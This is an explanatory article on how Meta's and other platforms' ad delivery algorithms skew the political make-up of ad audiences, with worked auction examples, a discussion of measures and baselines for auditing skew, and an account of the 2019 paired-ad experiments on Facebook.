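# How ad delivery algorithms skew the reach of political ads, and how to audit them

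## How a platform decides who sees a political ad

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues paid Facebook to show Democratic and Republican campaign ads to the same audience of North Carolina voters, at the same time and with the same budgets (*Ad Delivery Algorithms*, 2019). Registered Democrats made up over 65% of the people who saw the Democratic ads, but under 40% of those who saw the Republican ads.

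Facebook's ad delivery produced that split without anyone asking for it. Ad delivery is the automated process by which a platform chooses which users see an ad, when they see it and what each showing costs. Campaigns depend on this process far more than they once did. Ali and colleagues cite a forecast that put the online share of US political marketing at 28% for the 2020 elections, against 0.2% in 2010. An ordinary campaign would have had trouble noticing the split, because Facebook's reports to advertisers at the time broke an audience down by age, gender and location, but not by political leaning.

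### Targeting and delivery

Two different parties choose the audience of an online ad, at two different moments.

The advertiser first chooses who may see the ad. This step, called targeting, doesn't determine which of those people will see it. On Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, a campaign can target people by age, place or interests. It can also upload a list of names, email addresses or phone numbers, which Meta matches against its accounts to build a "custom audience".

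In the second step, delivery, the platform chooses who gets the ad, because the eligible audience (everyone who fits the targeting and is active on the platform) is usually much larger than the budget can cover. Delivery skew is a difference that arises in this step between the people who get the ad and a stated baseline, such as the whole eligible audience.

The advertiser must also choose an objective, which has a large effect on who sees the ad. Under "reach", the platform tries to show the ad to as many different people as the budget allows. Under "traffic", it looks for the people most likely to click through to the campaign's site. Ali and colleagues expected political advertisers to use mostly these two. Meta has since retired several older objective names and merged its reach and impressions settings, so the options available in 2019 don't exactly match today's, but they serve the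 same function. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, the system uses the optimization goal, which is the objective as applied to one group of ads, "to decide which people get your ad". If a campaign optimizes for clicks, the platform therefore favors likely clickers within whatever audience the campaign targets.

### One ad slot, step by step

When there is room for an ad in someone's Instagram feed, the system first gathers the ads whose advertisers included that person in their chosen audience, according to an Instagram help page about machine learning. *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), a Meta engineering post, describes the job as retrieving and ranking thousands of ads within milliseconds.

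Each of those ads needs a bid. Advertisers rarely set bids auction by auction, and would struggle to do it well because they do not see the auctions. They usually rely on automatic bidding, in which the campaign hands over a budget and Meta's software bids for each impression, meaning one display of the ad on one screen. According to Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads*, the software bids high when the impression is likely to serve the advertiser's goal and low when it is not. An advertiser who wants more control can cap the bid or set a target cost per result. Under the plain lowest-cost strategy in Meta's *Bid Strategy*, there is no cap, and the system raises the effective bid as needed.

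The platform combines the advertiser's bid with two predictions, the estimated action rate and the quality score. The estimated action rate is the probability that this particular user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Instagram says the inputs may include activity on and off Meta's own apps "as well as other factors", a phrase that could cover almost anything else. The quality score rates the ad itself, based on feedback from people who viewed or hid it and on signs of low quality such as sensationalized language.

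Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that combines them:

> Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The ad with the highest total value gets the slot. Imana and colleagues point out that, in practice, Meta's machine learning controls all three terms in the formula, including the bid, and the advertiser sees none of them.

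According to Meta's guidance, an advertiser who sets a bid usually pays around that amount per result, or less. Advertisers mostly pay by impression, even when their goal is clicks, and the standard unit is the CPM, the price of 1,000 impressions. An ad's relevance affects its price as well as its ranking. In documentation that Ali and colleagues quote, Facebook told advertisers that "more relevant ads often cost less and see more results".

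The platform then uses views, hides, clicks and purchases as data for its next predictions, so an ad's estimated action rate in later auctions depends partly on who saw it in earlier ones.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, which leaves out the quality score, a campaign bids $2 per click. The model predicts that 1.0% of users whose politics match the ad's ("aligned" users) will click, against 0.6% of non-aligned users. In both groups, the best competing ad is worth $15 per 1,000 impressions.

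| | Aligned users | Non-aligned users |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Predicted click rate | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Expected clicks per 1,000 impressions | 10 | 6 |
| Value of the ad per 1,000 impressions | $20 | $12 |
| Value of the best rival | $15 | $15 |
| Result | Wins | Loses |
| Bid per click needed to match the rival | $1.50 | $2.50 |

The ad reaches only the first group. To reach the second, the advertiser would have to bid just over $2.50 a click, about a quarter above its actual bid.

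Because each auction has one winner, a modest difference in predicted clicks means that one group sees the ad and the other doesn't. This happens only when the best competing ad is worth between $12 and $20 per 1,000 impressions. If it were worth $10, the campaign would win both groups, and at $25 it would win neither. On a real platform, the competition changes from user to user and from minute to minute, so only some auctions fall in that range. This is a reason to expect lopsided audiences more often than completely one-sided ones.

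A higher bid does not remove the effect. At $2.50, the ad is worth $25 in the first group and $15 in the second, so it beats more rivals in both. But against rivals worth between $15 and $25, it still wins only aligned users, and this range is higher and slightly wider than before.

If the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, a common auction rule, the campaign pays a CPM of $15 in either group. But a click costs $1.50 from an aligned user and $2.50 from a non-aligned one. The CPMs can also differ once the quality score is included. If an ad's quality score is worth $3 per 1,000 impressions in one group, its bid needs to contribute only $12 to beat the same $15 rival there.

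If the campaign had chosen reach instead, the "action" would be roughly the showing itself, so differences in click rates should drop out of the calculation. A reach objective should therefore probably produce less skew, but this isn't guaranteed because the formula still includes the quality score. Ali and colleagues used the reach objective and still found that non-aligned users cost more to reach.

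### Budgets and pacing

Pacing is how the software makes a budget last. With the standard setting in Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling*, the system enters an ad into every relevant auction and adjusts its bid to spend the budget smoothly over the day. If an advertiser turns this off, the ad enters all eligible auctions at its maximum bid and may exhaust its budget by the afternoon. After any budget change, the system needs time to learn a new optimal bid. Meta advises advertisers who must make changes to make no more than two or three a day, early in the day. It is safer to make none during a test.

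The size of the budget affects skew. In the same illustration, suppose each group offers 100,000 impressions a day at a CPM of $15. A budget of $500 buys about 33,000 impressions, all of them among aligned users, because their clicks cost less. With a budget of $2,000, the first $1,500 buys the whole aligned supply. The system must then raise its bid to spend the other $500, which buys about 33,000 impressions among non-aligned users. The non-aligned share of the audience rises from zero to a quarter, with no change in the ad or the targeting.

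Meta warns in *Bid Strategy* that costs can rise as an advertiser uses up the least expensive opportunities or increases its budget. Ali and colleagues found that the skew in an ad's audience was most acute for small budgets, so a local candidate with a few hundred dollars is probably more exposed to it than a presidential campaign.

Feedback can then reinforce this pattern. Suppose the model is mistaken, and non-aligned users would click 0.9% of the time. At that rate, the ad would be worth $18 per 1,000 impressions and would beat the $15 rival. But the platform never shows them the ad, so it never collects the clicks that would correct the estimate. The extent of this effect depends on how much the platform experiments with ads whose click rates are uncertain and learns from similar ads, and outsiders cannot see either.

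### What "without anyone intending it" means

The example didn't need a political variable. If the aligned users were relabelled "people who have clicked on ads like this one", the numbers would be the same. The model only needs a record of behaviour that correlates with politics, and Meta's records are rich. For ad ranking, Meta summarises each user as an embedding, a list of 72 numbers. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the embedding draws on information such as the pages a person has liked and how many times they have clicked on an ad. Following a senator's page therefore gives the model a good deal of information about a user's politics, even if the user never states a party.

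A political skew can therefore arise unintentionally, but only in the narrow sense that no person chose the political result. The campaign wanted clicks, and the engineers wanted accurate predictions and may never have thought about this ad.

The phrase does not mean that the uneven delivery was an accident, because Meta chose to optimize, and optimizing means sending different ads to different people. Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta (one part-time), call the resulting differences "intentional". They examined 181,890 A/B tests, in which an advertiser runs two or more versions of a campaign on randomly divided groups of users, and compared the people who saw each version. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. The same check on 3,204 "lift" tests found gaps that large in 0.16% of comparisons.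 Lift tests compare people eligible to see a campaign with a random group from whom Meta withholds it, so delivery should not unbalance the two groups.

The 22% can't be attributed to ad content alone, because many of those A/B tests also varied budgets, placements or targeting between versions. The imbalance shrank considerably once the researchers kept only tests with matching settings. Still, the figure shows that ad delivery normally produces uneven audiences. Burtch and colleagues defend them on the grounds that advertisers want to know how a campaign will perform with delivery included. That seems right for a shoe shop, but their defence doesn't address whether it makes sense to maximize clicks when the product is a candidate.

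### Why broad targeting leaves more to the platform

In late 2019, the debate over political ads was almost entirely about targeting. Twitter announced a ban on political ads. Ellen Weintraub, then chair of the US Federal Election Commission, replied that platforms should instead limit narrow targeting, so that "a broad public can hear the speech and respond". Google soon restricted how election advertisers could target their ads.

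The problem with this remedy is that the platform has more control over who sees an ad when the targeted audience is much larger than the budget can reach. If a campaign uploads a list of 10,000 voters and can afford to reach nearly all of them, the platform decides the order and the price but leaves out few people. If the campaign instead targets a whole state with five million users on a budget that reaches 50,000, the platform excludes 99 of every 100 users in the state, and it chooses them by total value.

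Ali and colleagues likewise concluded that limits on targeting will not be enough to get political ads to people with diverse views, and that advertisers who target broadly may give the platform even more influence. This does not mean that narrow targeting is better for public debate. A campaign that uploads a list of only its own supporters also gets a one-sided audience, but it at least chose that audience and can be held accountable for it.

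### Meta, Google and TikTok in 2026

Meta still describes its auction in nearly the same terms, as based on bid, estimated action rate and quality, but the models that make the predictions have changed a great deal. Meta (2025) introduced its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), a very large model whose learning the company passes on to its other ad models. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), by August 2026 the company was training GEM on several thousand of the newest graphics chips and had quadrupled the computation in twelve months. In a related system, a slow model works offline to summarize thousands of a user's past clicks, views and purchases, and a fast model weighs the stored summary against each candidate ad during ranking. Meta credits this work, together with other model improvements, with 6% more conversions (purchases and similar actions) on Instagram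 and 3% more on Facebook.

Meta (2026) also describes a new model for ranking ads, the Adaptive Ranking Model, which has been live on Instagram since the last quarter of 2025. It raised click rates by 5% and conversions by 3% for the users it covered. The system routes each request to a simpler or more complex model based on the person's context and intent, so different models may score ads for two users in the same audience.

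These gains are all in clicks and conversions, so they don't show whether the political make-up of audiences changed. Better prediction could push the 1.0% and the 0.6% in the example further apart, or bring them closer by finding the non-aligned users who would click. Settling which would take new experiments, because those from 2019 measured a system that Meta has largely rebuilt. Meta says that features describing an ad's content are especially helpful for new ads and for advertisers with little history. Both conditions apply when an auditor runs a new ad from a new account, so the ad's content may steer delivery before any user has reacted.

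Automated campaign tools give the platform even more control over who sees an ad. Meta's *Bidding* lists campaign budget optimization, which divides one budget among a campaign's groups of ads. If an advertiser tries to reach both parties' voters by setting up a group for each, most of the money may go to whichever voters are cheaper to reach. Automatic placement lets the system decide whether an ad runs on Facebook or Instagram, whose audiences differ. Meta's "value rules" return some control by letting advertisers adjust bids for certain audiences, though bidding more can mean paying more. The trade site The Keyword, in *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, reports that Meta's aim for 2026 was for advertisers to supply only a business goal and a budget, which would leave the choice of audience to the platform.

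Google describes a similar ranking process with different inputs. For search ads, the ranking score combines the bid, the quality of the ad and website, the context of the person's search and other factors, according to Google's *The ad auction*. That context can reveal more about a person's interests than scrolling through Facebook does, for example when someone searches for a candidate's name. On the Display Network, which places ads on other companies' sites, the ranking uses bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*. Because campaign goals affect this ranking much as they do at Meta, a similar skew is possible in principle, but the experiment on North Carolina voters provides evidence only about Facebook.

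Whether a platform accepts political ads depends on the place and the week. Meta accepts them in the United States, but *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in early October that the company would again limit them in the week before the midterm elections. *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day. Here’s What to Know* (Greenwood, 2026) described the rule as a block on new social-issue, electoral and political ads. Researchers therefore could not launch a test with new political ads that week, when the question of who sees such ads is most pressing.

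Google accepts US election ads from verified advertisers. *Google Ads Adds Commercial Exemptions To US Election Advertising Policy* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google exempted ads from this policy if they feature a candidate solely for a government program or a commercial product and make no political references. Neither Google nor Meta sells political ads in Washington State. In court papers covered in MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026), Meta said the state's disclosure rules were so burdensome that they had forced it, Google and others to ban such ads there.

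TikTok bans paid political advertising and restated this policy before Israel's 2026 election, according to The Jerusalem Post's *TikTok sets policy for AI-generated content ahead of Israel's Knesset elections*. The ban leaves no approved campaign ads whose delivery anyone could audit, but TikTok still decides which ads count as political. According to Chen (2026), in *TikTok reportedly bans ads for Musk documentary before its wider US release*, TikTok reportedly refused ads for a documentary about Elon Musk in October because it said their political content broke its policy. That refusal came before any auction and meant that no one would see the ads on TikTok.

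## Choosing a measure of skew and a baseline

To simplify the North Carolina result, suppose Democrats made up 65% of the audience for the Democratic ads and 40% of the audience for the Republican ads, a gap of 25 points. How skewed each audience was depends on the baseline, which here is the Democratic share of the eligible audience. If that share was 50%, Democrats were overrepresented by 15 points among people who saw the Democratic ads and underrepresented by 10 points among people who saw the Republican ads. If it was 60%, the same delivery data give figures of 5 and 20 points. A figure for the skew therefore means little unless the auditor states the baseline.

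An auditor should settle this before buying any ads, along with what to count: impressions, people or money.

### Four baselines

**A paired ad** gives the best evidence that the platform caused a skew. As in the North Carolina test, the auditor runs two ads that differ only in content under the same conditions. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) measures skew as the difference between the two ads in one group's share of the audience. If women cost more to reach that week, or fewer of them are online, the effect is the same on both ads and cancels out. The paper calls pairing the only known way to isolate the delivery algorithm from such factors.

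However, comparing a pair of ads shows only relative skew. If the platform skews both ads equally toward men, the difference is zero. An auditor who paired ads from two similar Democrats would probably find little difference, even if both audiences were very lopsided. The difference also doesn't show which ad is skewed, unless the auditor has good reason to think that one of them is neutral. An ad for music in general can serve as a neutral partner for a hip-hop ad, but it's hard to think of a neutral campaign ad.

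One baseline is **the eligible audience**, the people who could have seen the ad. Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads uses this baseline. It counts users as active if they have seen at least one ad on Meta in the past 30 days, and weights them by how many ads they saw. If a targeted audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the women see twice as many ads, the baseline is two-thirds female. This is a reasonable way to define an ad's normal share of the traffic, but it treats any existing imbalance in that traffic as neutral. A departure from this baseline doesn't show its cause, which could be the platform's predictions or rival advertisers bidding for the same people.

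Outsiders also can't observe this baseline directly. In their evaluation of Meta's system for correcting skew, Imana and colleagues uploaded lists balanced by race and gender, yet the corrected ads still went to audiences that were on average 42% Black and 45% male. Meta had matched some groups to accounts more often than others, so the matched lists were 43% Black and 45% male. An auditor who used the original 50/50 lists as the baseline would have mistaken this imbalance for skew in delivery. To check for uneven matching, an auditor can upload each group separately and compare Meta's estimated audience sizes.

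**The electorate** is the right baseline for judging whether an ad reached a cross-section of voters. It can't isolate the algorithm's effect, because the result also depends on who uses the platform and whom the campaign targeted. General population figures are a poor substitute because they include people who can't vote. In Switzerland, only about 5.6 million of the 9.1 million residents can vote (Capozzi, 2025, *The Direct Democracy Paradox*).

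**The audience the advertiser wanted** is the baseline for checking whether an ad reached the people it was meant to reach. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a US state agency that was using Google ads to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, in line with the state's population, although most business owners were men. A local campaign might reasonably want to reach mostly pensioners, so an ad can match this baseline perfectly without reaching a balanced audience.

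Researchers who work from an ad archive usually have to infer whom an advertiser wanted to reach from its targeting settings, as Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023) did in *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*. This inference is imperfect because a party that leaves the age setting open may still want to reach some age groups more than others. Capozzi instead compares each party's audience with that of all other political ads in the archive. This is similar to comparing paired ads, but without the controls, and Capozzi acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of targeting from those of delivery.

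### The variance formula

Once the auditor has a baseline, the settlement offers a simple way to summarize the distance from it:

> Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, and the delivered audience is 40% men and 60% women. Each share is off by 0.10, so the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. This is the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to match the baseline. The sum is halved because it counts each move twice, once in the group the impression leaves and once in the group it joins.

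The formula also works for more than two groups. If the eligible audience is 40% Democratic, 35% Republican and 25% unaffiliated, and the delivered shares are 55%, 25% and 20%, the absolute differences are 15, 10 and 5 points. Half their sum is 15 points, or 0.15.

Statisticians call this "variance" the total variation distance, to distinguish it from the usual variance, which averages squared deviations. It doesn't show which groups are overrepresented, so an audience of 60% men would also have scored 0.10 in the first example. An auditor should therefore also report the signed difference for each group.

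Chance also pushes the score up. If a platform assigned 300 impressions by coin flip, the variance from a 50/50 baseline would still average about 0.02. Averaging signed differences across hundreds of small ads removes this error, but averaging their scores does not, because the errors in the scores are all positive.

### Impressions, people and prices

The settlement applies its formula to impressions, which can hide a very uneven audience. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Each group receives 100 impressions, so the variance from a 50/50 baseline is zero. But 99% of the people reached are men, so the variance by reach is 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.50. They recommend measuring variance by reach for this reason.

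Impressions still matter, since seeing an ad five times may affect a voter differently from seeing it once. The simplest solution is to report each group's reach along with its average impressions per person. In the example, those averages would be 1 for men and 100 for women, which makes the problem obvious.

Reach can also be more precise than impressions. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) used "unique views", the archive's term for reach, because Meta publishes exact numbers for these but only ranges for impressions. But adding up reach across ads doesn't give the number of people reached, because a person counts once for every ad they see. The ads in the paper's European dataset had over 5 billion unique views, in an election with about 373 million eligible voters.

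Besides CPM, which counts impressions, there are two other common units of price:

- **Cost per 1,000 people reached** is the CPM multiplied by the average number of impressions per person. At a CPM of $15, an ad that each person sees twice costs $30 per 1,000 people.
- **Impressions per euro** is the CPM turned upside down. A CPM of €8 equals 125 impressions per euro, and a higher number means a cheaper ad.

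The average of these ratios depends on how the ads are weighted. In the German data of Bär and colleagues, ads averaged about 127 impressions per euro, but dividing total impressions by total spending gives about 112. The first figure describes the typical ad, because it gives a €50 ad as much weight as a €50,000 one. The second weights ads by spending, so it describes what a typical euro bought.

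Comparing prices can reveal a disparity that audience shares can't. If one ad targets only women and another only men, neither audience can show a gender skew, but one may cost much more to reach. For *The Cost of Reach*, researchers placed 135 identical ads from the accounts of three Dutch parties, aimed at nine audiences. One party paid 9% to 11% less per 1,000 users.

### Measuring a shift in age

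The variance formula ignores the order of age groups. Moving 20% of an audience out of the 25–34 group scores 0.20 whether they move to the 35–44 group or to the over-65s. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far people move. It is the smallest average change in age, in years, that would turn one audience's age distribution into the other's.

If the three groups have typical ages of 30, 40 and 70, the first move is 20% of people times 10 years, or 2 years. The second is 20% times 40 years, or 8 years. The result depends on the age the auditor assigns to each group, and for "65+" that age is mostly guesswork.

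The Wasserstein distance between two audiences can be large even when their average ages are equal. For example, an audience split evenly between 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds has the same average age as one made up entirely of 40-year-olds, but the distance between them is 10 years. The distance also doesn't indicate whether the actual audience was older or younger than the targeted one. In Germany, Bär and colleagues found similar distances between targeted and actual audiences for the far-right AfD (4.89 years) and the Left party (4.69), although the AfD's audience was generally older than targeted and the Left's was younger.

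### Units that make a skew look larger

Bär and colleagues measured gender skew in the European election as "excess male share", the male share of viewers minus the female share. A 6-point rise in this measure means the male share rose by only about 3 points, because the female share falls as the male share rises. For example, if an audience shifts from 54% men and 46% women to 57% men and 43% women, the excess rises from 8 points to 14.

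In the study's main result, ads from populist parties had an excess male share 6.2 points higher than other parties' ads, all else equal, which means the share of men in their audience was about 3.1 points higher. The abstract describes the result as a 6-point higher "male share", which is twice the actual difference. The error doesn't affect the regression, but anyone who quotes the abstract will overstate the finding.

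Odds ratios can mislead in a similar way. Capozzi reports that the audience of the right-wing Swiss People's Party leaned male by "+36%". This figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.36, which is the ratio of men to women in the party's audience divided by the same ratio for all other ads. If half the audience for the other ads were men, the party's audience would be about 58% men, a difference of 8 points. An odds ratio of 1 would mean only that the party's audience had the same gender mix as the audience for all other ads, which may itself be unbalanced.

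### Missing and inferred labels

All these measures require the auditor to know which group each viewer belongs to. Meta's ad archive and its reports to advertisers don't include viewers' politics, so auditors use voter records, where these exist, or infer it.

Even gender is often missing. Google labels users male, female or unknown. Suppose an ad's audience is 40% male, 30% female and 30% unknown. Dropping the unknown users makes the audience look 57% male, but the true figure could be from 40% to 70%. Corpus and Koenecke point out that unknown users aren't a random sample, because they are more likely to be poor or non-binary. An auditor should report unknown users as a separate group and show the range of possible results.

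Labels can also be wrong. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann applied it to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race appears in the state's records. When they accepted only estimates with a probability above 50%, about 47% of the people labelled Black were White, and 14% of those labelled White were Black. Raising the threshold to 70% cut the first figure to 38% but left fewer people to include in a test.

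Under simplifying assumptions, Imana and colleagues prove that such errors in a paired-ad test create no skew, on average, where none exists, but shrink any skew that does exist. Mislabelling mixes the two groups together, which makes them look more alike.

Label errors can severely shrink the measured gap. Suppose one ad reaches 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of White users, while the ad it is compared with reaches 10% of both. With correct labels and groups of equal size, the ads' audiences are 43.5% and 50% Black, a gap of 6.5 points. With the error rates above, the measured gap is about 2 points. With 2,000 viewers per ad, a gap must be at least roughly 2.6 points to be statistically significant, so the audit would probably miss the skew. In simulations with about 650 impressions per ad, label errors hid true gaps of roughly 4 to 13 points.

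The paper proposes correcting for these errors by measuring the error rates on people whose race is known, ideally from the same population as the test audience, and using them to estimate the true audience from the platform's totals. In the simulations, this recovered the hidden skew. But the correction accounts only for the expected error, not for the uncertainty around it. When it scales up a small measured gap, it also scales up any part due to chance, so false alarms are a real risk. A sensible check is to run two copies of the same ad and see how often the corrected test reports a difference.

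It is less clear that errors in political labels also shrink the skew. The proof assumes that delivery responds to people's true attributes, whatever label the auditor uses. Ali and colleagues narrowed some audiences using Facebook's own inferences, such as an interest in "Donald Trump for President". If Facebook bases both that label and its delivery on the same clicks, an ad's delivery could skew more by label than by people's actual politics, and the audit would then overstate the political skew. Party registration avoids this problem, though it is an imperfect guide to how someone votes.

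The table matches common audit questions to a measure and a baseline.

| Audit question | Measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Does an ad's content change who sees it? | Difference in a group's share of people reached | A paired ad |
| Does the audience match the people who could have seen the ad? | Variance formula, applied to reach | The eligible audience |
| Did the ad reach a cross-section of voters? | Signed difference in each group's share | The electorate |
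| Did the advertiser get the audience it wanted? | Signed difference in each group's share, with unknown users listed separately | The advertiser's stated goal |
| How far did the audience's ages shift? | Wasserstein distance, plus the difference in average age | Any of the four, if age data exist |
| Does one party pay more to reach the same people? | Cost per 1,000 people reached | An identical ad from another party |

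## Testing delivery with paired ads

The best-documented paired-ad test of political delivery is still the one Ali and colleagues ran in 2019, released as a preprint that year and published in revised form in 2021. The results predate the rebuilding of Meta's ad system, but the method is still in use. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes paired ads as the method that existing outside audits of ad delivery use.

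### Using location to reveal party

Facebook reported viewers' locations but not their politics, so Ali and colleagues built audiences that let them infer a viewer's party from the viewer's region. The regions were groups of media markets, the areas used in television ratings. They could do this in North Carolina because the state's public voter file lists each voter's party registration and the personal details needed for a custom audience.

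The design has five steps:

1. Split the state's media markets into two regions of similar population. Charlotte and Greensboro made up one region, and Raleigh-Durham, Wilmington and Greenville the other.
2. Build an audience from registered Democrats in the first region and registered Republicans in the second.
3. Compare Facebook's estimates of how many people in each group it could reach per day, and trim the larger group until the estimates match. In one audience, 70,000 Democrats balanced 63,137 Republicans.
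4. Build another audience with the parties reversed, so that the Republicans come from the first region and the Democrats from the second.
5. Run every ad to both audiences at the same time with the same budget, and count the viewers in each region.

For the estimates in step 3, the researchers entered a huge budget, such as $1 million a day, so that the figure included everyone on the list who used Facebook daily, not just those a small budget could reach. They needed this workaround because Facebook had stopped telling advertisers how many uploaded records matched an account, after researchers showed that those counts could leak personal information.

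Step 4 matters because an ad may appeal more to one region than to the other for reasons unrelated to party. Suppose Facebook ignores party but sends 60% of the Sanders ad's impressions and 45% of the Trump ad's to the first region. The table shows the share of viewers an auditor would count as Democrats.

| Audience | Sanders ad | Trump ad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats in first region, Republicans in second | 60% | 45% | +15 points |
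| Parties reversed | 40% | 55% | −15 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An auditor who used only the first audience would report a 15-point political skew that doesn't exist. Pairing the ads doesn't remove this error, because the two ads have different regional appeal, but reversing the parties does.

Travel can still cause errors. If a Charlotte Democrat sees the ad on a trip to Raleigh, the auditor counts that person as a Republican. Like the errors in inferred race, these errors should shrink a real gap without creating a false one. If a tenth of each party's viewers saw the ad in the wrong region, a true gap of 5 points would look like 4.

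### The split among registered voters

Ali and colleagues copied one ad from Donald Trump's campaign and one from Bernie Sanders's, and added a neutral ad that encouraged people to vote. They targeted each ad at four audiences, two for each arrangement of the parties, for a total of 12 ads at $20 a day each.

| Ad | Democrats among viewers | Difference from neutral ad |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | About 69% | +22 points |
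| Neutral | 47% | – |
| Trump | About 39% | −8 points |

Judged against the neutral ad, the Sanders ad seems to account for most of the 30-point gap. That result depends on how neutral a call to vote is and how well the size estimates balanced the two parties. Measured against an even split, the shifts would be 19 and 11 points.

The researchers used the "traffic" objective for these ads to copy the set-up of earlier experiments on job and housing ads. The result shows what happens when an advertiser wants clicks, but not whether an advertiser who only wants an ad to be seen would get the same split.

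The researchers found no statistically significant skew among political donors. They used federal records of people who had given Trump or Sanders at least $200, and added smaller Democratic donors from the fundraising platform ActBlue. They then randomly divided all 210 US media markets into two sets and ran six ads.

They suggest that Facebook may not have known enough about these users to predict which ads they would find relevant. This is possible but odd, since someone who gives a candidate $200 probably leaves more evidence of their politics online than the average registered voter. The test also had half as many ads as the voter test, and the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't establish that delivery was even.

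### The price of reaching the other side

The remaining experiments used the "reach" objective and were billed by impression, so Facebook had no direct financial reason to favor likely clickers. They also used Facebook's own labels for users, such as "Likely engagement with US political content (Liberal)", instead of the voter file.

In nine short tests around eight towns and counties, Ali and colleagues targeted both a Sanders ad and a Trump ad at liberal and conservative audiences of similar size. Liberals made up a larger share of the Sanders ad's viewers every time. In one comparison, they made up over 60% of the Sanders ad's viewers and 25% of the Trump ad's.

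These percentages are shares of an ad's viewers, not of the users it targeted. An ad's audience can be 60% liberal even if the ad reached only 1% of the liberals it targeted. *Facebook has already decided how you're going to vote*, a news article from Northeastern University, where several of the researchers worked, mistakenly reported that 60% of the liberal users saw the Democratic ads.

The percentages also mean something different from those in the voter test because each audience here had its own equal budget. In the voter test, one budget covered both parties, and Facebook could divide it. If both budgets are spent in full, an ad's audience shares depend only on the price of reaching each group. If reaching a conservative costs twice as much as reaching a liberal, the audience will be two-thirds liberal. A 25% liberal audience for the Trump ad would mean that reaching a liberal cost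 three times as much as reaching a conservative.

The skew was weaker in audiences of more than about 10,000 daily users, even though a larger audience would seem to give the platform more room to choose. The separate budgets probably explain this. In a small conservative audience, the Sanders ad soon runs out of the few people Facebook considers receptive, and must then be shown to people who are more expensive to reach or stop running. A large audience contains enough receptive conservatives to use up the ad's budget. Ali and colleagues suggest much the same explanation but did not test it.

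They then ran ads for a week in August 2019 to test whether a campaign could reach the other side by persisting. They spent up to $100 a day on each combination of ad and audience, and showed each person an ad only once that week. Facebook estimated the audiences at about 34,000 liberals in Michigan and 38,000 conservatives in Michigan and Wisconsin.

| Ad and audience | People reached on first day | First-day CPM | People reached in a week |
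|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders ad, conservatives | 4,772 | $15.39 | 17,964 |
| Neutral ad, conservatives | 6,584 | $12.65 | About 23,000 |
| Trump ad, conservatives | 7,588 | $10.98 | 21,792 |
| Neutral ad, liberals | 6,822 | $12.07 | About 23,000 |

On the first day, the Sanders ad cost 40% more per impression than the Trump ad for the same conservative audience. Compared with the neutral ad, the Sanders ad cost 22% more and the Trump ad 13% less. The price difference alone would have cut the Sanders ad's reach by 29%, but it reached 37% fewer people than the Trump ad. The rest of the gap must have come from lower spending or from showing the ad to some people more than once.

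By the end of the week, the Sanders ad had reached 3,828 fewer conservatives than the Trump ad, a shortfall of 17.6%. The gap had narrowed, but reaching more conservatives had become more expensive. The first 1,000 cost the Sanders ad about $10, and another 1,000 cost about $37 once it had reached 10,000. Among liberals, the same ad's cost per 1,000 rose from about $5 to $15.

Comparing two ads on the same day understates the penalty, because the cheaper ad is already being shown to people who cost more to reach. When the researchers compared costs at the same number of people reached, the non-aligned ad cost 2 to 3.5 times as much as its rival. By the end of the week, reaching 1,000 liberals cost $21 with the Sanders ad and over $40 with the Trump ad.

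The researchers had expected to reach almost everyone in these audiences, but the Trump ad reached only about 57% of the estimated number of conservatives. The Sanders ad aimed at liberals nearly stopped delivering after two days, leaving over $250 of its $700 budget unspent. Facebook may have overestimated how many people an ad could reach in practice, so the test doesn't show how much it would cost to reach everyone in an audience.

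Facebook replied that nobody should be surprised when ads about a candidate reach people in that candidate's party. According to Northeastern University, the spokesman Joe Osborne added that campaigns can reach whom they want "with the right targeting, objective, and spend". The week-long test partly supports this, since a Sanders ad aimed only at conservatives reached almost 18,000 of them, but the Trump ad needed far less money to reach conservatives. Alan Mislove, one of the researchers, called the reply an oversimplification, though he accepted that the effect may not matter when a campaign is raising money from its base.

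### Identical ads with different linked pages

People react differently to a Sanders ad and a Trump ad, and those reactions could influence delivery while the ads run. To remove this factor, Ali and colleagues made copies of one ad that had an American flag and a call to register to vote. The copies looked identical to users, and clicking any of them led to the same government information. But Facebook's automated review read a different linked page for each copy. One page had content from Trump's campaign, one had content from Sanders's, and one was neutral.

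The copy that Facebook associated with Sanders still went to a more liberal audience than the one it associated with Trump, although the difference was much smaller than the 30 points in the voter test. In the preprint, the Sanders copy cost 1.5 times as much as the Trump copy to reach the same number of conservatives, and the Trump copy cost 1.2 times as much as the Sanders copy to reach the same number of liberals.

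Users could not tell the copies apart, so their reactions can't explain a consistent difference in delivery. Facebook must have used the linked page to predict who would find the ad relevant. It may have learned to do this from people's past reactions to similar pages, so the result rules out only reactions to these ads as the cause.

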